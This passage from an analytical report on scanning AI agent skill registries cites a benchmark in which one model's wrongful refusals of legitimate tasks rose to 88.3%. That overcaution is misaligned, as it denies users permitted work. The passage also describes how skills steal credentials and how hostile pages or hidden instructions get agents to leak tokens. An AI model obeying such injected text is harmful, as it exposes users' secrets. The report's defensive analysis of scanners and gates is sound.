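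Most importantly, the researchers left three advisories out of their reachability check because these reported a malicious release of a package instead of an accidental flaw. That made sense for their question, but a registry gets both kinds of warning from the same database. If the registry moved all dependency alerts down its list, it would rank a warning that a package steals passwords below one about an ordinary coding mistake.

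Reachability is also the wrong test for a malicious package; what matters is whether anything installs or loads it. An accidental flaw does nothing until hostile input reaches a particular function, but a malicious package can run its code as soon as a script imports it. One of the PyPI packages in the Zenity campaign did this, and the cloned Paperclip repository later gained code that ran during installation.

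The study therefore doesn't contradict OWASP's Critical rating for supply chain compromise, which covers hijacked accounts, poisoned packages and mass malicious uploads. But if a company rated every outdated package Critical, about half of the skills with resolvable dependencies would have a Critical finding, though an attacker could reach the flaw in roughly one of every 33.

The rating comes from OWASP's version 0.5 and may change. According to Adversa AI, whose researchers were among the reviewers of version 1.0, OWASP published that version on 17 August 2026 and is withholding its severity ratings until a finished version of AIVSS is available, which OWASP expects at the end of the year. Version 1.0 also has a separate entry for instructions fetched from outside, so OWASP could later rate them separately from compromised packages.

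## Credential theft and careless handling of secrets

A skill that connects to an online service usually needs a password, key or access token, so a finding about credentials can indicate theft, carelessness by the skill's author or normal use. The table separates four cases that often get the same label.

| Case | Who is harmed | What an attacker still needs | What revoking the secret achieves | Reasonable severity |
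|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting secrets and sending them out | The user | Nothing, once the skill runs | Stops further use, but doesn't bring back stolen data or money | Critical |
| Reading a credential the task needs | Nobody | A separate flaw or a successful prompt injection | Rarely necessary | None by itself |
| Putting a user's secret where the model or logs can see it | The user | A later injection, or access to the logs | Ends the risk if nobody has used the secret yet | High for a powerful secret, Medium for a narrow one |
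| Publishing the author's own secret in the package | The author, and anyone whose data the secret opens | A copy of the package | Ends the risk if nobody has used the secret yet | High for the author, usually Low for someone installing the skill |

### Theft and ordinary use

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill, advertised as a weather forecast tool, whose script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker's address. The user could cancel the stolen keys afterwards, but the attacker might already have copied the data those keys gave access to.

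Some secrets, such as cryptocurrency private keys, can't be cancelled. Unit 42 reports that a group of ClawHub skills sent these keys to the skills' author through the messaging service Telegram. Anyone who holds a key can move the coins, so the owner's only remedy is to move them to a new wallet before the thief does.

Every program that logs in to a service sends a secret over the network, so sending one isn't enough to show theft, and the recipient matters more. A calendar token normally goes to the calendar service, so sending it to an unrelated server needs an explanation.

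SkillScan's ratings don't separate these cases well. Liu and colleagues rate reading credential stores as a High pattern, and their published example comes from a real skill. The code shown only loads access tokens for a web service and for Google from a credentials folder, and doesn't send them anywhere. A skill that connects to Google has to read its token, so this example fits the second row of the table better than the first.

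The taxonomy also classifies reading credential files as privilege escalation but harvesting environment variables as data exfiltration. It describes this as a judgement call, since an Amazon cloud key gives access to the same account wherever the user stores it. The choice affects the total for each category but not the severity, because both patterns are rated High.

Snyk's taxonomy draws the line in a better place, since it keeps theft (Critical) apart from careless handling and embedded secrets (High).

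Skills use credentials for ordinary purposes far more often than they steal them. Chen and colleagues ran skills that looked suspicious and recorded what happened to the credentials. Of the 1,427 skills that showed a warning sign, reviewers judged 907 (63.6%) benign because they declared their use of credentials and needed it. Only 83 (5.8%) were malicious. Blocking every skill with a warning sign would therefore stop about 11 benign skills for each malicious one.

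A credential can make a skill's flaws worse even when the skill legitimately needs it. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 264 of the ClawHub skills with an exploitable flaw in their own code, and 46% both read a secret and used the network. An attacker who runs one command in such a skill has a secret to steal and a way to send it out.

### How a printed secret reaches the model

Programmers often print values while testing a script. Ordinarily, the text appears in a terminal window and causes little trouble. But an agent's software captures everything the script prints, including error messages, and adds it to the model's context so that the model can use the result. The software doesn't normally distinguish passwords from other output.

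After logging in, one skill for Google Workspace printed an access token and a refresh token into the conversation. A program can use a refresh token to get new access tokens when old ones expire. If the agent later opened a hostile web page, the page could contain instructions to put the tokens in a web request or a link, much as the altered PowerPoint skill did with a password.

Printing a secret adds risk even when the agent can already read the file where it is stored, as an agent on a laptop often can. The attacker no longer has to use hostile text to make the agent open a credential file, which the user or a sandbox might stop. The secret also goes to the company that runs the model, and a copy may stay in the session log after the user has removed the skill.

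A skill can cause the same problem without any script. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) describes several whose instructions make the agent handle secrets directly:

- `moltyverse-email` tells the agent to give the user an inbox address that contains the account key.
- `buy-anything` has the agent ask for a card number and security code and put them into a shell command. With the user's permission, it also saves them for the next purchase. The skill assures users that its own service never sees the card, but the model does.
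- `prompt-log` exports old sessions without removing secrets, so a user who shares a transcript may publish a key.

How easily a deceived agent gives up a secret varies with the model and the task. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of agents against phishing, found that every model disclosed sensitive information, at rates from 19.9% to 76.7% in its directed setting. When agents worked more autonomously, Claude Opus 4.8's disclosure rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but its rate of wrongful refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%, so this is hardly a usable defence. Both Chen and colleagues and Li, Guo and colleagues recommend removing secrets from a script's output before the model receives it, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

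### Confirmed leaks on ClawHub

As part of their study of accidental flaws on ClawHub, Li, Guo and colleagues looked for skills that print secrets. Their software traced credentials through each skill's code and flagged 2,511 skills in which a credential might reach the output. In 433 of these, the lines around the print command also mentioned a credential.

A researcher checked all 433 and confirmed 22 leaks, or 5.1%. The other 411 printed something harmless, such as a server's name, the name of a key instead of its value, or a value with most characters hidden. A registry that automatically blocked all 433 would have blocked these by mistake.

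The count of 22 is a minimum. The team also checked 100 of the 2,075 flagged skills that had no credential mentioned near the print command and found six leaks, which suggests about 125 more, with an uncertainty range of roughly 60 to 260. In five of the six, the script read the secret in one function or file and printed it in another, so a wider search around the print command would still have missed the leak.

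Together, the confirmed and estimated leaks come to about 147 skills, or 0.3% of the registry.

### Why another study found many more

Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SkillScan, studied a different registry, SkillsMP. They drew a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed there in February 2026 and used software to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate in Claude Code with fake credentials, three times normally and three times with a hostile instruction in the content it read.

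Credential problems were confirmed in 520 skills (3.1%), of which 437 were careless and 83 malicious. The largest group, 352 careless skills, exposed secrets through logs, debugging output or similar channels.

| Study | What counts | Skills covered | Skills found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Instructions or commands that handle secrets insecurely | 3,984, mainly from ClawHub | 283 (7.1%) |
| Chen and colleagues | A secret reaches any person or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs | 17,022 from SkillsMP | 520 (3.1%), including 352 (2.1%) through output |
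| Li, Guo and colleagues | The code prints the real value of a secret | 48,682 from ClawHub | 22 confirmed (0.05%), about 147 estimated (0.3%) |

Most of the difference between Snyk's count and the ClawHub leak count probably comes from where the researchers looked. `moltyverse-email` exposes a key through its instructions, and a search for print commands in Python and JavaScript can't find that.

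The gap between 352 and 22 comes more from what each team counted as a leak. Chen and colleagues classed a skill as vulnerable if it leaked in at least one of the three hostile runs. That rule accounts for 237 of the 437 careless skills; these 237 leaked in at most one of their three normal runs. But the agent had the fake keys in its own environment, so a hostile page might have got it to print them without any help from the skill. The procedure they describe doesn't include a run of the same attack without the skill, which would have shown whether the skill contributed to the leak.

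At least 152 of the 352 output leaks must belong to this group, because only 85 careless skills had no output leak. That leaves at most 200, or 1.2% of the sample, that leaked consistently in normal use. That rate is still about four times the ClawHub estimate. Some of the remaining difference may be real, since running a skill can reveal secrets that don't appear in its code, and the registries may differ.

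The same 237 skills also weaken the claim that 89.6% of the 520 affected skills leak during normal execution, because they make up 46% of that group and mostly show how the agent behaves under attack.

### Secrets published in the package

An author who leaves a credential in a published skill gives it to everyone who downloads the file. Chen and colleagues found 107 such skills (0.6% of their sample). One web scraping skill contained the author's login cookies and attached them to every request, so its users were unknowingly browsing through the author's account.

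They found signs of AI-assisted programming in the change history of 72% of these cases. They suggest that coding assistants are spreading the practice of embedding secrets, but the figure can't show that without the same percentage for skills that have no embedded secrets.

Only revoking a leaked key makes every copy useless, because deleting it from a file doesn't remove it from other copies of the repository. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases after the researchers reported them, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

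An embedded secret can also be part of an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found secrets in 34 ClawHub skills and in about 24 (32%) of their 76 confirmed malicious skills. If both counts come from the same collection, most of the 34 were malicious. Attackers embed passwords to lock archives so that virus scanners can't inspect them, and tokens to log in to the server that receives the stolen data. A reviewer should therefore check what a secret unlocks before treating it as the author's mistake.

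Snyk's statement that the 283 skills with careless handling "are not active malware" needs a similar correction. The same detector flagged 63% of the confirmed malicious skills, or about 48, so roughly one in six of the 283 was probably malicious. Most were still the work of careless authors, but being flagged for careless handling doesn't rule out malice.

### What the secret opens

Snyk's rating for careless handling doesn't depend on how much damage a leak could do. According to Snyk's *clawhub-cli* (2026), an audit page on skills.sh, a skill failed with a High rating because its example puts a ClawHub login token on the command line. `buy-anything` belongs to the same class, although it exposes full card details.

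Other tools differ on how severe secrets left in code are. GitHub's *Hard-coded credentials*, the documentation for one of its code-checking rules, gives them a security severity of 9.8, which would be Critical on the CVSS scale, but lists the rule's general severity as only "warning".

In its guidance for handling exposed secrets, Palo Alto Networks bases severity on the type of credential. Its urgency rating also considers whether the secret still works, who can see it and what privileges it gives, and the company advises sorting by urgency first. This approach suits skills too. A token that can only read one calendar and that the user can cancel in a minute deserves Medium. A cloud administrator's key or a refresh token for a whole email account deserves High, and so does a wallet key, because nobody can revoke it.

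A finding's age shouldn't lower its rating. Palo Alto Networks points out that attackers can fully exploit an exposed credential from the first day, whereas an ordinary software flaw often becomes more dangerous as they learn how to use it.

### When to block and when to ask

A registry should block a skill that sends a secret to anyone other than the service it belongs to, unless the skill declares the transfer and needs it for its task. It should also block a skill that gathers secrets unrelated to its purpose and has a way to send them out. Li, Guo and colleagues used a comparable test to separate malware from honest mistakes. They classed a skill as malware only if it showed at least two of eight signs, which included reading unrelated credential stores and sending data to an unrelated address.

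In other cases, a reviewer has to compare the code with the description to judge whether a skill should be reading a credential. Chen and colleagues report that 76.3% of their cases could be recognised only by considering both. A script that reads a Google token is expected in a calendar skill but suspicious in a weather skill. Even when the code matches the description, the skill may be unsafe. Liu and colleagues found a cloud backup skill that collected API keys, SSH configuration files and passwords for code repositories, and sent them to a fixed address. A cloud backup normally sends data elsewhere, but this skill chose both the contents and the destination without asking the user.

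A skill's author should usually fix careless handling of secrets, but some skills can't avoid it. Snyk's *secret-scanning* (2026) fails a tool with a High rating because the agent must pass it text that may contain secrets, although receiving such text is the tool's purpose. Version A of the calendar skill can avoid the problem. Its script could read the token from an environment variable instead of putting it in a shell command, and a reviewer could ask for that change before approving the skill.

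## How reliably scanners and severity levels identify harmful extensions

If a registry blocks extensions by severity, the top levels should contain most of the harmful extensions and few harmless ones. Snyk has published enough figures to check whether its levels do this, and several research teams have tested scanners on skills they had labelled by hand.

### Which of Snyk's classes point to malice

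Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report the percentage of skills in which each class appears, both among their 76 confirmed malicious skills and across ClawHub as a whole. Dividing the first percentage by the second shows how well the class distinguishes malicious skills from the whole registry. A ratio of 1 means the class is equally common in both.

| Class | Snyk's severity | Confirmed malicious skills | All ClawHub skills | Ratio |
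|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded secrets | High | 32% | 0.7% | 46 |
| Prompt injection | Critical | 91% | 2.6% | 35 |
| Malicious code | Critical | 100% | 5.3% | 19 |
| Suspicious downloads | Critical | 100% | 10.9% | 9 |
| Careless credential handling | High | 63% | 7.1% | 9 |
| Unverifiable dependencies | Medium | 21% | 2.9% | 7 |
| Changes to system services | Medium | 39.5% | 7.6% | 5 |
| Third-party content | Medium | 54% | 17.7% | 3 |
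| Direct money access | Medium | 10% | 8.7% | 1.1 |

Snyk's severity levels match the ratios fairly well, since every Medium class has a lower ratio than every High or Critical one. The main exception is embedded secrets, which are rated High but separate the groups more sharply than prompt injection. That difference may be smaller than it looks, because Snyk counted 34 ClawHub skills with secrets, which would be 0.85% of 3,984 and give a ratio of 38. Direct access to money is almost useless as a sign of malice.

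A class with a high ratio can still miss most malicious skills. Blocking only skills flagged for embedded secrets would miss about 52 of the 76 confirmed malicious skills, while blocking only those flagged for prompt injection would miss about seven. Blocking every skill with a Critical finding would stop all 76 but also 458 others, so about one in seven blocked skills would be confirmed malware.

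These figures overstate how well the scanners detect malicious skills, because Snyk's researchers found the 76 malicious skills by checking ones that the same scanners had flagged. The set excludes any malicious skill the scanners missed, so the 100% for malicious code doesn't mean they find all of it. The 76 skills also aren't independent of each other. If many came from the party that mass-produced skills to one design, a single habit of that author could account for much of a class's percentage.

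OWASP says that all of Snyk's confirmed malicious skills combined malicious code with prompt injection, but the correct figure is 91%.

### What SkillScan's accuracy measures

Liu and colleagues compared SkillScan's results with those of two researchers who examined 200 skills without seeing the scanner's output. The researchers found vulnerabilities in 63 skills. SkillScan flagged 52 of these, a recall (the share of real cases found) of 82.5%. It also flagged eight of the other 137, so 52 of its 60 reports were correct, a precision of 86.7%.

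This accuracy is good, but it is measured against labels that record whether a skill has any vulnerability, not whether it is malicious. The study defines vulnerability broadly enough to include an unpinned package.

Reviewers manually checked the 87 highest-risk skills, which contained obscured code, harvested credentials or sent data to a confirmed outside address. They found clear signs of malice in 23 (26.4%), and the rest could have been either malicious or careless. If the same share held for all 1,619 skills in the High tier, about 430 would be clearly malicious, or 1.4% of the collection. The real number is probably lower because the 87 were the worst cases. The tier's label, "likely malicious", is therefore too strong for most of the skills in it.

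The findings also vary between runs. Liu and colleagues ran SkillScan's language model three times on the same candidates and got identical verdicts for 94.5% of them. When they reworded the prompt, agreement was 91.0%. A fixed table turns the detected patterns into severity levels, so a change in those patterns can change the severity level.

### Security tools

A skill for testing a company's defences may have to read credentials, search for sensitive files and attempt break-ins. SkillScan flagged 67.4% of the 89 security skills in its categorised sample. In the accuracy test, security tools caused four of its eight false alarms.

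Liu and colleagues reviewed 60 flagged security skills by hand and judged 68.3% to be legitimate tools working as intended. The other 31.7% had signs of a real problem, such as a deceptive description or hidden data transfer. Applying that 31.7% to the 67.4% flag rate gives an adjusted rate of 21.4%.

The paper describes the adjusted rate as still above the average for all skills, but it isn't above the paper's own average of 26.1%. The two numbers aren't really comparable anyway, because the paper doesn't make the same adjustment for other categories. System administration skills, for example, have an unadjusted rate of 54.5%, and many of them also need unusual privileges for legitimate reasons.

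Exempting security tools from scanning would be a mistake, since nearly a third of the flagged ones had a real problem and malware can easily pose as one. A High finding in this category is best treated as a reason to compare the skill's behaviour with its description.

### Six detectors on the same skills

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Registries use four of the six. The researchers used each detector's own verdict to decide whether a skill counted as blocked. If a detector gave no verdict, they applied a threshold to its score or severity levels. Ranges in the table show results with three language models.

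| Detector | Method | Malicious skills blocked | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's moderation engine | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and language model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and language model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
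| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

Skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6 had the best overall result, blocking 93.0% of malicious skills and 6.3% of benign ones. With GPT-5.4, the same detector caught slightly more malicious skills but blocked 30.8% of benign ones, so a registry that switches language models can get very different results from the same scanner.

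Real registries are probably harder for detectors than this test. Nearly three-quarters of the malicious skills were synthetic, and detectors tended to do worse on real ones. Yang and colleagues also left out skills that were risky but not malicious, or whose intent was unclear, which are the cases that give reviewers the most trouble.

The rule for blocking a skill can affect accuracy as much as the choice of scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) also tested Cisco's scanner, but judged each skill by comparing its number of alerts with a cut-off chosen on separate data. The scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills (91%) and wrongly flagged 33 of 60 benign ones (55%). In the test by Yang and colleagues, where a single High or Critical finding blocked a skill, the rules-only version caught far fewer malicious skills and raised far fewer false alarms. The two tests also used different samples,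 but a scanner's accuracy figure is still hard to interpret without knowing the blocking rule.

All these rates are based on attackers who mostly weren't trying to defeat the scanner being tested. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports research in which disguised malicious skills escaped most scanners most of the time.

### Why harmless skills get serious findings

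Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led detectors to block benign skills. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or files on the user's machine. Nearly half of those described normal contact with a service. For example, a detector blocked `clawcall`, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, for sending its access key to the company that issued the key.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), written by the maintainers of a library of research skills, also calls this pattern, in which a skill reads its own key and calls its own service, a systematic false alarm. The maintainers have an interest in calling it a false alarm, but they record a finding from another rule about data theft as genuine and say they have fixed it.

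Another 19% of the findings concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as a script that runs shell commands. An attacker could control the input in only about 1% of these. More than half involved only local input, such as the user's own files. Most of the rest came from misreading text or code, such as treating a documentation example as a command that would run.

Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, reports that SkillSpector's rules marked 15 of the 53 skills installed at the company Workloft "do not install". Almost all of the 15 were official plugins. One prompt injection finding, rated High, was for a passage that warned the agent about prompt injection and quoted a typical attack. Churchill concludes that the scanner flags both real threats and harmless code, but the test can't show that it catches real threats because nobody had established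 that any of the 53 skills was malicious.

Some of the skills blocked by false alarms had a real weakness. They followed instructions from downloaded files or from comments on code, which exposes them to indirect injection. The mistake was to treat that weakness as proof of malice, which is easy to do when a scanner gives both the same severity.

### Why malicious skills get low ratings

Severity levels also lead detectors to let through some attacks they have found. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,178 failures to block a malicious skill, counting each combination of detector, mode and model that missed a skill as a separate failure. In 660 cases (21%), the detector reported the malicious behaviour but rated it too low to trigger a block. When the scanners also used a language model, these low ratings accounted for 119 of the 200 misses by Cisco's scanner and 203 of the 454 by SkillSpector.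 Under SkillSpector's scoring formula, a skill with a single Critical finding can receive only a recommendation of caution.

In another 584 cases (18%), the language model discarded a valid finding as harmless or outside its task. These errors come from the review stage that removes false alarms. With two of the three models, SkillSpector's review lowered the share of benign skills it blocked from 17.3% to 7.0% and 10.3%, but it also cleared some malicious skills.

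Together these cases make up 39% of the misses. Better detection rules would not prevent them. A registry could catch some by sending every report of credential theft or hidden instructions to a human reviewer, whatever its severity, though this would add to reviewers' work.

### How often scanners agree

Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag, which suggests that severity labels don't measure one underlying danger. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but only one scanner flagged 6,032 of those (72%), and all five flagged just 33.

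Scanner results also differ widely on ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the registry's foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners: SkillSpector, a set of static rules, and VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of 67,453 skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. After correction for chance, agreement between pairs of scanners was only 0.045 to 0.082, where 1 is perfect agreement.

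SkillSpector and VirusTotal disagreed partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills, 48.7% compared with VirusTotal's 7.7%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, only 16% of the skills flagged by either scanner would have been flagged by both. The actual figure was 9.4%.

The scanners also look for different things. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware in files, while SkillSpector mainly reports risky instructions and excessive permissions. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 skills as malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. That comparison somewhat favours VirusTotal, because the review uses the scanners' results as evidence and may have repeated the antivirus engines' verdicts. VirusTotal did much worse on hostile text, flagging none of 19 malicious skills that relied on prompt injection in a test described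 by Hossain and colleagues.

A high SkillSpector score can also accurately reflect a skill's risk and still be a poor reason to block it. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that uses a login already on the computer to copy the user's meeting notes to local files. It scores 100, the maximum, but ClawHub's review rates it clean because it discloses what it does.

Agreement between scanners doesn't prove that a finding is correct. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases in which Cisco's scanner reported a High or Critical finding and their own language model also flagged the skill. They had a model compare each skill with the rest of its GitHub repository. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious, which suggests that both scanners had often reacted to the same harmless features.

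The 0.52% probably underestimates malice, though. The check relies on the repository being trustworthy, and the attacker in the Paperclip campaign copied an entire genuine repository, so a skill taken from that copy would fit its surroundings very well.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two annotators labelled 180 skills from a pool of 276 by whether each deserved human review, which is a broader test than whether it was malicious.

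| Scanner | Flags that the annotators agreed with | Skills needing review that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| Static rules | 74.8% | 21.7% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% |

The annotators thought an estimated 24.2% of the skills that no scanner had flagged needed review. The pool is small and covers only skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry. They are still a reason not to assume that a skill is safe when all three scanners pass it.

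### How many alerts are true

The share of alerts that are true depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. Let *p* be the malicious share of a registry, *r* the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alerts that are true = (*r* × *p*) / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

A scanner that caught 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones would do better than any of the six detectors in the table, but these rates are plausible. Help Net Security reports that SkillDetonate, a tool that runs skills in a sandbox, caught 87% of real malicious skills and had a false alarm rate near 2% on a synthetic benchmark.

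Suppose the registry has 100,000 skills. The first malicious share in the table, 0.16%, comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who confirmed it by running skills from two marketplaces. The second, 1.9%, comes from Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills out of 3,984.

| Malicious share | Malicious skills | True alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 160 | 144 | 1,997 | 7% |
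| 1.9% | 1,900 | 1,710 | 1,962 | 47% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the rows, because nearly all the skills are harmless in both. About 13 in 14 of the scanner's alerts are false on the first registry, and about half are false on the second. During a large campaign, when 7.7% of skills might be harmful, as Koi's figures show for ClawHub in mid-February, only 21% of alerts would be false.

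Both base rates are uncertain. They come from minimum counts, so the true shares may be higher. But Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills behind the 0.16% figure and accepted only 95 as malicious. That would lower the base rate to about 0.1%, and only 4% of alerts would be correct.

Existing scanners do worse than the hypothetical one. By the formula, 2% of alerts from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, the best of the six detectors, would be true at the lower base rate and 22% at the higher. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found low precision on real marketplace skills, where a rule-based scanner's precision was at most 1.1%, even assuming it missed nothing.

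Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's published reports on ClawHub skills and found that it recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills. If 1.9% of the registry were malicious and SkillSpector caught every one, only about 4% of the skills it advised against would be malicious. Some of the others would have real flaws, but they would get the same "do not install" recommendation as the malicious and harmless ones.

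Reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are true much more than catching more attacks does. At the 0.16% base rate, raising the hypothetical scanner's catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase that share from 6.7% to 7.4%. Halving its false alarm rate to 1% instead would increase it to 12.6%. For half of all alerts to be true, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 700 harmless skills.

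A clean result is still informative. At the same base rate, about one skill in 625 is malicious before the scan, compared with about one in 6,100 among those the hypothetical scanner passes. The second figure assumes that the scanner catches 90% of the attacks it faces in practice, which is doubtful when attackers test their skills against it before publishing.

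## Deciding what to block, what to review and what to allow

When malicious skills are rare, most findings rated serious are false alarms, so a gate that blocks on severity alone will mostly stop harmless software. A gate can also hold an extension until a person has reviewed it, or allow it with limits on what it may do. The best choice depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and how much a reviewer could find out.

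### What current policies do

Companies act on severity in different ways. NVIDIA advises publishers on when to release a skill. Cisco's *Scanner policies* describes the default install gate in DefenseClaw, a product for controlling agents inside a company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk advise marketplaces, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains ClawHub's current policy.

| Policy | Block | Hold or warn | Let through |
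|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Critical and High, until someone fixes or formally accepts them | No general rule | No general rule |
| Cisco | Critical, High and anything no rule covers | Medium, with a warning | No findings |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | No automatic rejection | Critical, until a person has reviewed it | Everything else, by implication |
| OpenClaw | Status Malicious | Status Review or Warn, which leaves the decision to the user | Status Pass |

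NVIDIA also lists remedies for particular problems. A publisher should declare or remove any undeclared ability the skill uses, and should upgrade a vulnerable dependency or document why it is acceptable. Hidden instructions should be removed before release. That makes sense for a publisher checking its own skill, but a registry shouldn't accept removal as a fix, because an attacker who deletes the hidden text has only learned what the scanner catches.

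Cisco's published default rules, which it calls simplified, have no entry for Low findings. They block anything unmatched, so a Low finding is blocked while a Medium finding only brings a warning. This may rarely matter, because the sample configuration in Cisco's *Skill scanner* reports only Medium findings and above. The gate also receives a confidence value with each verdict, but none of the published rules uses it.

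A threshold that works for one scanner can fail with another. Cisco lists a hard-coded production key as an example of a Critical finding and a disguised payload meant for the command line as an example of a High one. Snyk rates embedded keys High and disguised payloads Critical. A company that used Cisco's scanner but followed Snyk's advice to hold Critical findings would stop the leaked key but install the disguised payload.

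Users of Cisco's scanner can choose the severity at which a check fails, change the severity of a single rule or switch the rule off. Cisco's *Scan Policies* recommends a strict preset for outside skills, a balanced one for routine checks and a permissive one for trusted internal skills. The gate in Palo Alto Networks' *AI Skill Security Rules* works by threat class instead. An administrator decides for each of seven rules whether a finding blocks the skill or is only recorded. Threat class seems a better basis for a gate than severity, because the right response to a finding depends more on its class.

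ClawHub's policy has changed since the registry began scanning. OpenClaw originally approved skills that VirusTotal's language model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. The current audit combines SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and ClawHub's own review. An earlier edition of ClawHub's *Security Audits* still listed VirusTotal, but the current one does not.

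ClawHub now shows two labels. The audit status is a guide to how users should react, and the risk level describes how much power the release has. A skill that publishes posts can have Medium risk and the status Review without any sign of malice. Two labels are better than one, but they don't fully separate power from malice. High risk can mean either great power or malicious signals. ClawHub also leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary. That keeps the page readable, but users won't see an uncertain report of theft that might be worth checking.

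Anthropic's Software Directory Policy bans particular features instead of setting a severity threshold. An extension may not contain hidden or encoded instructions or direct Claude to fetch instructions from external sources, whatever the author's reason. It may not move money unless Anthropic agrees in writing. Access to money is almost useless as a sign of malice, so the ban on moving it makes sense only as a judgement about consequences. A directory can be strict because, as Anthropic explains, users can still add an unlisted connector if they have its address.

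### A decision rule

The choice between the three actions can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that an extension causes harm if the gate allows it, and *L* the loss if it does. *B* is the cost of blocking a good extension, *R* the cost of a review, and *s* the share of harmful extensions that a reviewer catches. Assume that reviewers never reject a good extension. The expected costs are

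- allow: *pL*
- block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- review: *R* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*

The gate should take the cheapest action. The table uses illustrative values of *L* = $10,000, *B* = $200, *R* = $25 and *s* = 0.9.

| Chance of harm | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $9,000 | $20 | $925 | Block |
| 0.03 | $300 | $194 | $55 | Review |
| 0.001 | $10 | $200 | $26 | Allow |

Allowing and reviewing cost the same when *p* = *R* / (*sL*), or 0.28%, and review is worthwhile above that point. Reviewing and blocking cost the same when *p* = (*B* − *R*) / ((1 − *s*)*L* + *B*), or 14.6%, and blocking is cheaper above that point. Anything with a *p* between these two values should go to a reviewer.

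Statisticians have studied this kind of middle option for decades. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a rule that Chow published in 1970, under which a classifier makes no decision unless its confidence is high enough. If making no decision is a fifth as bad as making an error, the classifier decides only when its confidence is above 80%. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to cases where some errors are worse than others, which produces two separate thresholds.

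*CATWAY* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or reject it. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 2 for asking about one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot carries it out only when the chance that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

The thresholds for extensions depend heavily on the size of the loss.

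| Loss | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.8% | 58% |
| $10,000 | 0.28% | 14.6% |
| $100,000 | 0.028% | 1.7% |

If the possible loss is $100,000, the gate should send even an extension with a 0.001 chance of harm to review. The blocking threshold also falls, because the reviewer still misses one harmful extension in ten and each miss now costs more.

Review quality matters about as much. If reviewers caught only half of the harmful extensions, review would be the cheapest action only between 0.5% and 3.4%. Real reviewers also reject some good extensions. If they rejected 10% of them, a review in the middle row of the first table would cost $74 instead of $55, but it would still be the cheapest option.

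### Estimating the chance of harm

None of the severity scales supplies *p*, so a registry has to estimate it from past results. In Snyk's scan, for example, 14.2% of the skills with a Critical finding were confirmed malicious. Under the illustrative costs, reviewing such a skill would cost $167 and blocking it $172. The difference is small, and the true share may be higher, so blocking may be cheaper. Holding the skill for review is still a sensible default because nobody can install it in the meantime.

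Some scanners let a language model estimate the chance that a skill is malicious. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines the model's verdict with its confidence. By default, the gate blocks a skill if the model calls it malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. If the model calls the skill suspicious, the gate quarantines it for human review at 0.5 or above and gives a warning below that. The listed defaults don't cover a malicious verdict with a confidence of, say, 0.6, though a person should review such a case.

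A model's stated confidence isn't necessarily a real probability either. An operator can test it by checking what fraction of the skills with a confidence near 0.7 were malicious. If only a third were, *p* for those skills is about 0.33 rather than 0.7.

### From threat class to action

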